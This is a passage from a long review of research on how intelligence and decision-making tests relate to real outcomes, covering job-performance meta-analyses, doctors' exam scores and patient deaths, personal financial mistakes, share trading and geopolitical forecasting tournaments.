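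The Indian results come close to the strongest sense of separability, in which some process produces one ability without the other. Ordinary schooling had taught many pupils to do written sums that they could not use in a market, and market work had taught many children to calculate in a market but not on paper. But both abilities are forms of arithmetic, which is much narrower than test intelligence or practical decision-making. The children also had other practical experience. A Delhi pupil who can't work out the price of two vegetables has still spent years dealing with friends, money and family.

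## Test scores and performance at work, from office jobs to hospital medicine

The studies of market sums and racehorses each covered one skill, and some covered only a few people. Research on employment covers hundreds of jobs, because employers want to know before hiring people whether they will do the work well. The US Employment Service alone ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery. The battery includes a measure of general cognitive ability, this field's name for test intelligence. In most of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and asked their supervisors to rate their work on a standard form.

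### How a meta-analysis reaches its estimate

One such study shows little by itself. The earlier Employment Service studies had about 75 workers each, and in a sample that size a true correlation of 0.25 could easily appear as anything from 0.02 to 0.45. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones, so chance errors mostly cancel out.

The average is still too low because supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at only about 0.5 or 0.6. Researchers therefore use Spearman's correction to adjust for unreliability in the ratings, but not in the ability test, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

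Many researchers then correct for range restriction, because the people a firm hires may vary less in ability than its applicants did. The size of this correction depends on u, defined here as the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among the workers in the study.

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance. Their estimate was 0.51, which would mean the two share 26% of their variance. The figure came from Hunter's earlier analysis of Employment Service studies in jobs of medium complexity, where the average observed correlation was 0.28.

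### Why the estimate fell

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that 0.51 was much too high an estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance, and lowered it to 0.31. They admit that they had used and taught the methods they now reject. About three quarters of the difference comes from changing the correction for range restriction.

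Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28 ÷ √0.60). He then corrected for range restriction using a u of 1.5. The table shows the results of applying the earlier range restriction formula to 0.36 with different values of u.

| u | Reason for this value | Corrected correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No range restriction | 0.36 | 13% |
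| 1.06 | Spread of scores in later Employment Service studies | 0.38 | 14% |
| 1.34 | Hunter's value, if applicants vary 10% less than he assumed | 0.46 | 21% |
| 1.50 | Hunter's value | 0.50 | 25% |

The published figure is 0.51 instead of 0.50, probably because of rounding.

Sackett and colleagues find a u of 1.5 implausible, because the employers in these studies had not chosen their workers by the test. Suppose a firm interviews its applicants and hires the best 30%, and interview scores correlate 0.5 with ability. Some able applicants will interview badly and lose out to less able ones who interview well. The spread of ability among those hired will therefore still be 90% of the spread among applicants, so u is only 1.11. For u to reach 1.5, employers would have needed a selection method that correlated at least 0.8 with the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found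 between ability tests and other selection methods were about 0.5.

They therefore corrected only for unreliable ratings. They also included jobs of every complexity and added two sets of studies from Europe.

| Studies | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 515 earlier Employment Service studies | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 264 later Employment Service studies | 0.21 | 0.27 |
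| 93 European studies | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 12 British studies | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Average, weighted by sample size | | 0.31 |

The researchers who first combined the European studies corrected the 0.29 to 0.62. They had an estimate of u for only about a sixth of their studies and applied the average of those estimates to all of them. But 78% of the studies had tested current employees, whose employers had probably not used the test to hire them.

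### Objections to the lower estimate

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter did not guess his value of u. He compared the spread of scores in each sample, as given in the test's manual, with the spread in the whole working population. They add that workers' scores can be close together for reasons other than hiring, such as people moving into jobs that suit their abilities and employers dismissing weak workers and promoting strong ones. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers also select for ability indirectly when they require a certain level of education.

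These are good reasons to expect some range restriction, but they don't show that u is as high as 1.5. An employer needs to know how well the test works among applicants for the same job, who are more alike than the workforce as a whole. In research that both sides cite, applicants' scores vary about 10% less on average. Ones and Viswesvaran would accept a correction that allows for this, which gives the 0.46 in the table. Sackett and colleagues would still object that later studies with similar procedures found a much smaller u of 1.06.

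Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the comparison with the whole workforce. The Employment Service was advising unemployed people who could apply for many kinds of work, not choosing among applicants for one job. The comparison also better fits the question of how closely test intelligence is related to good work among people in general. However, researchers have to assume that the trend among accountants would continue among people who could never have become accountants.

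Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that Sackett's group ranked selection methods against one another after correcting some for range restriction but not others. The objection matters for the group's claim that structured interviews predict performance better than ability tests do. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue that employers should keep using the tests.

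One result doesn't depend on who is right about the corrections. Ability predicts performance better in complex jobs, as these figures from Ones and Viswesvaran show:

| Type of job | Number of studies | Observed correlation | After their preferred corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

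The observed correlation between test scores and job performance is more than twice as high for professionals and managers as for unskilled workers. But the estimate for professionals and managers depends heavily on the corrections, which raise the shared variance from 10% to 55%.

### Studies from this century

Most of the data behind both 0.51 and 0.31 are decades old. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 when they corrected for unreliable ratings and, in studies that had tested applicants, for range restriction. At 0.22, a worker of above-average ability has about a 57% chance of above-average performance, compared with 67% at 0.51.

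It is unclear why the newer figure is lower. Sackett's group has suggested that the cause is a decline in manufacturing jobs and a rise in work that depends on dealing with other people. Ones and Viswesvaran, as well as Cucina and Hayes, object that jobs have become more complex, which should have raised the correlation. Ones and Viswesvaran also suspected that publication bias affected an earlier version of the analysis. By 2000 nearly all specialists accepted that ability predicts performance, so a new study may have been more interesting if it contradicted this or promoted a rival test. That could have lowered the average, but they give no direct evidence that it did.

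All of these estimates support separability only in the weakest sense, an imperfect correlation.

### Supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests

A supervisor's rating is an opinion about someone's work. As with Spearman's village children, correcting ratings for unreliability can't remove a mistake the judges share, such as overrating a charming worker.

Some researchers have therefore used hands-on tests, in which people carry out part of the job while an examiner scores them. Using Hunter's data, Cucina and Hayes calculated that ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests (3,281 people in 11 studies) but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (3,605 people in 12 studies). Both figures are corrected for unreliable measures of performance. Neither includes the disputed correction for range restriction, so that correction doesn't explain the gap.

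A large US Army study, Project A, had a similar result. Ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers and 0.63 with technical proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. But the proficiency measure also included tests of job knowledge. Soldiers who are good at tests would do well on these too, so 0.63 probably overstates how well ability predicts practical work alone.

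Cucina and Hayes also mention a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated 0.27 with how well they shot a handgun at a stationary target. They find it odd that reasoning should predict shooting better than it predicts performance in a whole job, and they attribute this to the ratings used to measure job performance.

Sackett and colleagues have a different explanation, that hands-on tests measure the best people can do and ratings measure what they usually do. A mechanic may check every bolt when an examiner is watching, but skip some on an ordinary day. Stanovich makes the same distinction between ability and inclination. Cucina and Hayes reply that personality predicted proficiency in Project A at least as well as it predicted the ratings, which would be surprising if proficiency measured only people's best efforts.

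Both explanations may be partly right. Ability seems to help people learn their jobs, since it correlated about 0.50 with job knowledge in Hunter's data. Similarly, in the shirt factory simulation, students who reasoned well did better mainly because they knew more about the factory. Workers can use their job knowledge in a hands-on test, but supervisors may care just as much about whether a worker turns up on time and helps colleagues.

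Neither measure is ideal for studying practical decision-making. Ratings cover months of real work but depend on a supervisor's opinion, while hands-on tests are more objective but aren't real work. Hospital records show whether patients survive, which is a result of real work that doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

### Exam scores and deaths in hospital

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients. All had recently completed residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States. At the end of residency, their training programmes gave them "milestone" ratings of their competence. Soon afterwards, they took the certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine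 (ABIM).

The researchers linked these scores to 455,120 hospital admissions of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital, because a good doctor in a hospital with very sick patients may have more patients die than a bad doctor elsewhere.

Patients whose doctors were in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients whose doctors were in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly 0.28 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 360 admissions. Patients of doctors with high exam scores were also less likely to return to hospital soon after leaving.

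The milestone ratings showed no association with deaths or readmissions. In this study, a written exam predicted patient outcomes better than the judgement of people who had watched the doctors work. One possible reason is that all the doctors took the same kind of exam, while each training programme rated its own residents. A strict programme may give an average rating to a doctor whom a lenient programme would rate highly.

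Ratings may also reflect prejudice. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* (2023) describes an earlier study in which Gray and colleagues examined how supervisors rated residents' medical knowledge. The ratings became less biased against Black, Latino and Asian residents after hospitals adopted milestone ratings in 2014, so the older ratings had partly measured something other than knowledge.

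Supervisors may still be able to recognise a bad doctor despite this result, because they may notice faults that rarely cause a death within a week, such as rudeness or poor record-keeping. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers still think the ratings may help training programmes follow a resident's progress.

### How far to trust the hospital results

Nobody assigned patients to doctors at random. Comparing doctors within a hospital removes differences between hospitals, but high scorers may have trained at better programmes or be more careful, and either could explain both their scores and their patients' survival. Gray and some of his co-authors worked for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its exam matters. Brateanu, Auron and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, discussed the study in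 letters to JAMA, which had published it, and Gray and his co-author Bruce Landon replied.

The result is good evidence that written tests can measure something that matters in practice, but weaker evidence about test intelligence in general, because the exam is not an intelligence test. It covers the knowledge and judgement that hospitalists need every day, and a clever person who had never studied medicine would fail it, so it is more like the shirt factory's knowledge test than Raven's matrices.

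ABIM has since studied its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which tests certified doctors continuously instead of in one sitting. ABIM (2025) reports an analysis of more than 260,000 Medicare admissions and more than 4,000 hospitalists who took the assessment in 2022 and 2023. The researchers again compared doctors within the same hospital. Patients of higher-scoring doctors were less likely to die within seven days of admission or to be readmitted within seven days of discharge.

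In *ABIM publishes flawed research trying to correlate Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment*, an anonymous critic on a forum for medical students and doctors objects to the study's timing. The critic quotes a statement that the patients' outcomes came two years before the doctors took the assessment. If this is right, the study shows that doctors' knowledge and patients' outcomes are correlated, but not that the assessment predicts later outcomes. It would also be unclear whether doctors who had treated patients well went on to learn more.

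A July 2026 study of general internists and older Medicare patients is closer to decision-making because it looked at what doctors chose to do. According to ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026), patients of doctors with higher scores were less likely to receive tests and treatments that provide little or no benefit. The doctor usually decides whether to order a scan, while a patient's death depends on much besides the doctor.

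ABIM staff also took part in this research. A broader review, which ABIM describes as independent, found that doctors with better exam results had lower patient mortality, fewer complaints to regulators and lower malpractice payments. They also prescribed more appropriately and took better care of patients with diabetes. Because the review covered several kinds of outcome and workplace, the link is less likely to be a quirk of one set of hospital records.

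### Predicting the results of one doctor

Exam scores are a poor guide to an individual doctor's results, even if the association is real. Doctors in the 2024 study had about 66 admissions each on average, and at a death rate of 3.5%, about 2.3 of those patients would be expected to die within seven days. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of exam scores amounts to fewer than 0.2 deaths per doctor (66 × 0.0028), while chance alone would typically move the number up or down by about 1.5.

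These figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between doctors' exam scores and their patients' death rates. If exam scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. Each additional standard deviation on the exam therefore goes with a death rate about 0.11 percentage points lower. With 66 patients per doctor, chance alone gives death rates a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. The correlation is then no stronger than about −0.05 (−0.11 ÷ 2.3), so exam scores account for at most about a quarter of 1% of the variance in death rates.

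Most of that weakness comes from luck, because so few patients die within a week that one doctor's death rate is a very unreliable measure of skill. Range restriction probably weakens the link further, since everyone in the study had already completed medical school and residency. So a hospital could not use the scores to tell which of two doctors will lose fewer patients next year. But assuming doctors in the bottom quarter handled a quarter of the admissions, about 320 fewer patients would have died if their patients had survived as often as those of the top quarter.

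## Surveys and records of personal and financial decisions

One divorce or bankruptcy, like the death rate among one doctor's patients, depends too much on luck to be a good measure of skill. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by asking each person about dozens of different events. They can also look in bank records for choices that were mistakes when people made them, whatever happened afterwards.

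### A decision test and a list of bad events

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, combined a set of rationality tests into one battery. The battery now has six parts:

- Framing: participants see the same choice twice, for example once with a 75% success rate and once with a 25% failure rate. They should answer the same way both times.
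- Sunk costs: someone has paid $100 towards a $200 ring when another shop offers the same ring for $90. The $100 is gone either way, so they should buy the cheaper ring.
- Decision rules: Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating. Participants have to find it in a table of five players.
- Risk: participants estimate their chance of having a car accident next year and, separately, of having none. The two should add up to 100%.
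- Confidence: participants mark statements true or false and say how sure they are. Someone who is 90% sure on average should get 90% right.
- Social norms: participants estimate how many people their age think it is sometimes OK to steal. The researchers compare the estimates with what participants actually think.

*Adult - Decision Making Competence*, from the Canadian business school UBC Sauder, reports that total scores correlated 0.61 with Raven's matrices. That is slightly above the 0.54 that Burgoyne and colleagues found between rationality and intelligence.

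The same researchers wrote the Decision Outcomes Inventory, a list of 41 bad events, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. People report which events happened to them in the past ten years. For 35 of the events, they first answer whether the event was possible for them. For example, only people who have taken a plane can have missed a flight.

People with higher scores on the decision test reported fewer bad events. Test scores correlated 0.29 with avoiding such events, which is 8% shared variance. The inventory is fairly reliable because it covers so many events. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, found a reliability of 0.76 for a Swedish version, and the decision test's reliability was 0.83. Correcting for measurement error with these figures raises the correlation only to about 0.37, so even perfectly reliable versions of both measures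 would probably share less than 15% of their variance.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link remained after they controlled for Raven's matrices, reading comprehension, social background and demographics. They take this as a sign that the decision test measures something beyond intelligence. But the decision test, like MicroDYN, may partly measure aspects of intelligence that the other tests missed.

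### Which events go with low scores

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, analysed each event in the inventory separately. They used the original data from 360 people in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, recruited through social-service and other community organisations. People in the lower half of decision test scores had experienced 32.3% of the events that were possible for them, compared with 24.8% in the upper half.

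The last column of the table shows how the odds of an event change when a person's score is one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for age and social background. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A figure below 1 means people with higher scores were less likely to report the event.

| Event | Lower half | Upper half | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
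| Evicted before the lease ran out | 23.6% | 3.4% | × 0.28 |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% | × 0.42 |
| Electricity, gas, water or cable cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% | × 0.55 |
| Divorced | 26.2% | 9.3% | × 0.61 |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | × 0.92 |
| Got blisters from sunburn | 25.0% | 27.3% | × 1.04 |
| Lost more than $1,000 on shares | 46.4% | 48.9% | × 1.04 |
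| Owed more than $5,000 on credit cards | 30.1% | 43.6% | × 1.49 |

The decision test is clearly related to evictions and abandoned jobs, but hardly to sunburn or losses on shares. Its link with bankruptcy nearly disappears after the adjustment. In the same analysis, people from poorer backgrounds had more than eight times the odds of bankruptcy. Good decisions may do little to prevent bankruptcy when someone has no savings to cover a hospital bill.

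High scorers were more likely to owe large sums on credit cards. Parker and colleagues suggest that some of their younger respondents had spent part of the ten years in high school, too early to run up such debts. Banks may also give high scorers higher credit limits, and a person can't owe $5,000 on a card with a $1,000 limit. The inventory records whether someone has had a credit card, but not their credit limit.

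Across all 41 events, the standardised coefficient for the decision test was −0.26 on its own and −0.15 after the adjustment. With the adjustment, the test by itself accounts for less than 2% of the variance in bad events. This share could be too low if bad decisions make people poor, because adjusting for poverty then removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. It could be too high if the adjustment captures poverty badly, because some of poverty's effect then remains in the coefficient. Parker and colleagues had only a rough measure of social background, based on the organisation through which they recruited each person.

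The inventory also relies on people to remember and admit these events. If careful people remember more of their mistakes, their records will look worse than they should. The inventory also doesn't show whether an event was bad for that person. A divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, or it may have been the other spouse's choice. Among the 175 Swedes whom Geisler and Allwood surveyed, people who had avoided more of the events reported fewer daily hassles (r = −0.31), but they weren't significantly more satisfied with their lives (r = 0.13).

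### Following people from 19 to 30

These surveys measured decisions and events at the same time, so they can't show which came first. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used a study that followed children from about age 11, many of whom had fathers with a history of drug or alcohol problems. At 19 they took a youth version of the decision test, and 146 of them took the adult version at 30.

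The two scores correlated at 0.50, even though the tests were different and taken 11 years apart. The correlation fell to 0.33 when the researchers controlled for vocabulary and for a measure that combined a puzzle test with tests of self-control. The scores therefore partly reflect something lasting that the ability tests didn't measure, though vocabulary and a few short tasks don't cover all of intelligence.

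Evidence about behaviour is weaker. People with higher scores had been less delinquent as teenagers, according to reports their mothers gave when the participants were 14, so the finding doesn't rely on the participants' own memory. But those reports came five years before the first decision test, so the scores could not have predicted the behaviour. After the researchers controlled for ability, most of the adult test's links with behaviour and background were no longer statistically significant. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite one study that measured decisions first, in which scores at age 10 or 11 predicted interpersonal problems two years later.

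### Critical thinking compared with IQ

In *Predicting real-world outcomes*, Butler, Pentoney and Bong (2017) made the bolder claim that critical thinking predicts life events better than intelligence does. They gave 244 students and adults an intelligence test, a critical thinking test and a similar list of bad events. *Critical thinking skills are more important than IQ for making good decisions* (Fradera, 2017) describes a typical critical thinking question, which might ask whether preschool should be compulsory because children who attend it do better at school. A good answer would point out that these children may also have richer parents.

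In Butler and colleagues' data, critical thinking correlated −0.330 with bad events and intelligence correlated −0.264. They found that adding critical thinking to intelligence improved the prediction, and wrongly concluded from this that critical thinking was the stronger predictor. A weaker predictor can also improve a prediction if it adds new information. Brown and Ritchie (2019), in *Just another week in real-world science*, showed that the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

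Critical thinking and intelligence correlated 0.38 with each other. Based on their correlations with bad events, intelligence alone accounts for 7.0% of the variance in those events and critical thinking alone for 10.9%. Together they account for 13.1%, which is about 6 percentage points more than intelligence alone and about 2 more than critical thinking alone. About 87% of the variance remains unexplained.

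Brown and Ritchie also found the published regression coefficients did not match the published correlations. Butler could not give them the data, and the output file she sent matched neither set of figures. The journal told them it would correct only a missing minus sign. These problems make the exact figures doubtful, though a modest link between critical thinking and fewer bad events is plausible.

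As a rough estimate from the same figures, intelligence and the decision test together explain about 3 percentage points more of the variance in bad events than intelligence alone. This assumes that intelligence correlates −0.264 with bad events among people like those in Pittsburgh too, and 0.61 with the decision test. It also assumes that different intelligence tests and different lists of events are interchangeable, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

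### Two mistakes in bank records

Agarwal and Mazumder (2012), in *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making*, avoided relying on memory by matching the test scores of people who had served in the American military in 1993 with bank records from 2000 to 2002. The scores came from the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which combines two mathematics tests with two verbal ones. The researchers looked for two mistakes that cost people money for no benefit.

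One was a mistake people made after moving debt to a new credit card. Suppose someone moves a $2,000 debt to a new card that charges very little interest on it for six months, but a high rate on new purchases. She buys $100 of groceries with the new card and pays $100 towards its balance at the end of the month. Under the rules of the time, her payment went towards the low-interest $2,000 debt, and she kept paying the high rate on the groceries. If she had used her old card, which now had no debt on it, she could have paid off the groceries without interest. People in this position should have made all their purchases with the old card.

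About a third of the 480 people in the sample did this from the start, another third worked it out within six months, and the rest never did. People whose test scores were one standard deviation higher were 24 percentage points more likely to work it out. Everyone above the 70th percentile eventually worked it out, while most people below the 50th did not.

The other mistake was to accept an overpriced loan. A homeowner who wanted to borrow against her house first estimated its value, and the bank then made its own estimate. The interest rate depended on the debt as a share of the house's value, with steps at 80% and 90%. For example, an owner with $150,000 of debt might value her house at $200,000, a share of 75%. If the bank valued the house at $180,000, the share would be 83%, and the loan officer could charge more than the normal rate for shares between 80% and 90%. The owner could avoid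 this extra charge by turning the loan down and applying again with the bank's figure.

About 14% of 1,380 borrowers accepted a loan after such a mismatch. The mismatch raised their interest rate by an average of 2.69 percentage points, or nearly $4,000 over the life of a typical loan. Borrowers whose scores were one standard deviation higher were about 11 percentage points less likely to accept a loan after a mismatch.

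Mathematics scores accounted for most of both results. The table shows the change in percentage points for each additional standard deviation on one test, with scores on the other tests and people's finances and backgrounds held constant.

| Test | Worked out the card strategy | Accepted the overpriced loan |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic reasoning | +12.5 | −4.9 |
| Mathematics knowledge | +13.4 | −4.8 |
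| Word knowledge | +1.3 | −2.7 |
| Paragraph comprehension | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Neither verbal test had a detectable effect on the card mistake, and only word knowledge had one on the loan mistake.

Mathematical skill may help people calculate what a loan will cost. But in a separate national survey, Agarwal and Mazumder found that people with higher mathematics scores were also more patient, and a patient borrower may be more willing to apply again even if she is no better at calculating the cost. The loan result is also limited because the bank's records don't cover what people did after they turned a loan down. Some borrowers who accepted may have needed the money that week and known exactly what it would cost.

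### Intelligence and share trading in Finland

Finland gave an intelligence test to nearly every man of military age for two decades, so researchers there can study almost a whole generation of men instead of volunteers. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009) found in *IQ and Stock Market Participation* that men were more likely to own shares later in life with each step up the test's nine-point scale. This was true even among the richest 10%, who could all have afforded to invest. They also used data on siblings, which help to separate intelligence from shared family background.

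Whether owning shares is a good decision depends on how much risk a person wants to take, so the same researchers' study of how people trade is more informative. In *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa report that investors with high scores chose better shares and timed their trades better. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Suppose someone owns one share that has risen from €10 to €14 and another that has fallen from €10 to €6. If he sells the first only because he can't bear to take a loss on the second, he is basing his decision on the price he paid.

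The men took the intelligence tests before they traded, so good investments can't have raised their scores. Trading resembles everyday decisions more than an exam does, because investors choose when to act and nobody tells them which facts matter. However, trading shares is unusually numerical, and the researchers studied only men who had chosen to do it.

### Income, wealth and financial trouble

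In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), Jay Zagorsky used a long-running survey of Americans born around 1960 to test whether more intelligent people are richer, as we would expect if they avoid costly mistakes. After adjusting for other differences between people, he found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Problems with bills, credit limits and bankruptcy did not fall steadily as IQ rose, and in some IQ ranges they increased.

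Wealth depends on inheritance, divorce and house prices as well as on how people manage money, so the wealth result does not show that intelligent people are bad with money. Zagorsky's adjustments may also have hidden part of the effect of intelligence. If intelligence helps people stay in education and education helps them save, comparing people with the same education leaves out that benefit.

Most later studies do link lower ability to financial trouble. Agarwal and Mazumder cite work by Gerardi, Goette and Meier, who found that people with weak numerical skills were much more likely to fall behind on mortgages during the financial crisis. In *Cognitive ability and financial capability*, 12% of Americans with low cognitive ability had used a credit card to borrow cash, which is usually expensive, compared with 2% of the others. In another survey, Agarwal and Mazumder found that mathematical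 ability predicted savings and wealth in later life. The Dutch households that made more consistent choices were wealthier too. Some of these studies measured numerical skill or consistency instead of IQ, which may be why their results are stronger than Zagorsky's.

### How much test scores explain

How much of the variation in bad decisions test scores explain depends heavily on the decision. Before any adjustments, military test scores accounted for 6% of the variance in who accepted an overpriced loan, close to the 7% that intelligence explained in Butler's list of life events. The military scores accounted for 26% of the variance in who worked out the card strategy, a correlation of 0.51. The card problem is more like a test than the others, since it has one right answer that a person can find by reasoning. People also had six months to notice the interest charges, so one careless moment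 mattered less.

Age was the best predictor of bad events in the Pittsburgh data, with a coefficient of −0.36 compared with −0.15 for the decision test. Older people reported fewer bad events, although fluid intelligence declines with age. They did worse than younger people at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. Experience may have taught them to give up on failing plans, but they may also have had fewer opportunities for some of the events, such as being thrown out of a bar.

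Personality and knowledge also matter. Weller, Ceschi and colleagues (*Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, 2018) tested 804 Italians and found that conscientious, open-minded and honest people scored higher on four parts of the decision test. NEFE, an American foundation that promotes financial education, estimates that financial knowledge affects people's financial decisions more than twice as much as fluid intelligence does. NEFE has an interest in that result, and people with high fluid intelligence probably acquire financial knowledge more easily.

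Different abilities may also help with different kinds of decisions. Agarwal and Mazumder found that mathematical ability did not predict whether older people took their medication, but other cognitive abilities did. A high mathematics score is therefore better evidence that someone will handle a loan well than that they will look after their health.

All these correlations support separability in its weakest sense. There is little evidence on whether teaching can improve decisions without improving school performance, but Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe one experiment in which American high school students took a history course that drew attention to how historical figures had made decisions. The students' scores on the decision test improved, but they also learned more history.

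## Forecasts checked against what happened

Lists of bad events depend on people's memories, and bank records reveal a mistake only where one option was plainly worse. Forecasts avoid both problems because people write down how likely an event is before it happens, and anyone can later check whether it did. The person who sets the question doesn't know the answer either, unlike the author of a rationality test. A forecaster can also answer a hundred questions in a year or two, so luck affects their average score much less than it affects whether they go bankrupt.

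### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which meteorologists also use. For each possible outcome, the score squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), then adds up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Ana gives "yes" a 70% probability every time, Ben gives it 100%, and the answer turns out to be yes seven times.

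| | Score when the answer is yes | Score when the answer is no | Average over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (70%) | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Ben (100%) | 0 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0.60 |

Both favoured the right answer seven times out of ten, but Ben's score is worse because he was certain even when he was wrong. Saying 50% every time would have given him a better score of 0.50. Ana would have scored 0.44 if she had said 60% or 80%. The rule therefore rewards people for giving the probability they really believe.

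### A tournament on world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to predict political events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. They often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began a tournament to find better forecasting methods. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, beat four other university groups two years in a row.

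Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters who had taken part in both years. IARPA chose the 199 questions, which included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Forecasters answered 121 questions on average and could change an answer until the question closed.

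Forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every outcome the same probability. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, much higher than most measures of real decisions.

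### Who forecast well

Before each season, the forecasters took tests of ability and political knowledge and answered a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence fairly even when it goes against one's own beliefs. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. Those who were trained learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with higher values on a measure tended to be more accurate.

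| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Numerical skill | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before answering | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Combined scores on the ability tests correlated 0.22 with forecasting accuracy, as did political knowledge. Knowledge helps because headlines can mislead. In 2011, for example, a forecaster who knew how the United Nations works would have expected the permanent members of the Security Council to delay a vote on recognising a Palestinian state, while someone who had only read that most members of the General Assembly favoured recognition might have concluded that it was close.

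The figure for numerical skill means little, because the test had only three questions and nearly everyone found them easy. Its reliability was 0.11.

The other correlations with ability are probably too low as well. Every forecaster had a university degree, and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short version of Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between Raven's and accuracy from 0.23 to 0.29. If scores in the whole population were spread 1.5 times as widely as among these forecasters, also correcting for range restriction would raise it to about 0.41. But 1.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has run such a tournament with a representative sample.

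The best forecasters were only slightly more able than the rest. From a correlation of 0.23, we would expect the most accurate tenth to score about 0.4 standard deviations above the average forecaster on Raven's, or about one more correct answer out of 12. The gap between the average forecaster and the Toronto students was larger.

Accuracy in the tournament was most strongly linked to how often people updated their forecasts, measured by the number they made per question. Part of this link comes from timing, since someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline knows more than someone who answered months earlier and never revised. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the link with updating disappeared, while the links with ability and knowledge remained. Frequent updating therefore seems to be a sign of effort more than of good initial judgement. More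 intelligent people also updated more often, which accounts for part of their advantage.

The project assigned forecasters to teams at random, so the better results of team members are good evidence that teamwork improves forecasts. Team members shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. If about half the forecasters worked in teams, the correlation of 0.30 means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked alone. Based on the correlation of 0.22, two people working in the same way would have to differ in ability by nearly three standard deviations for the expected difference in their accuracy to be as large.

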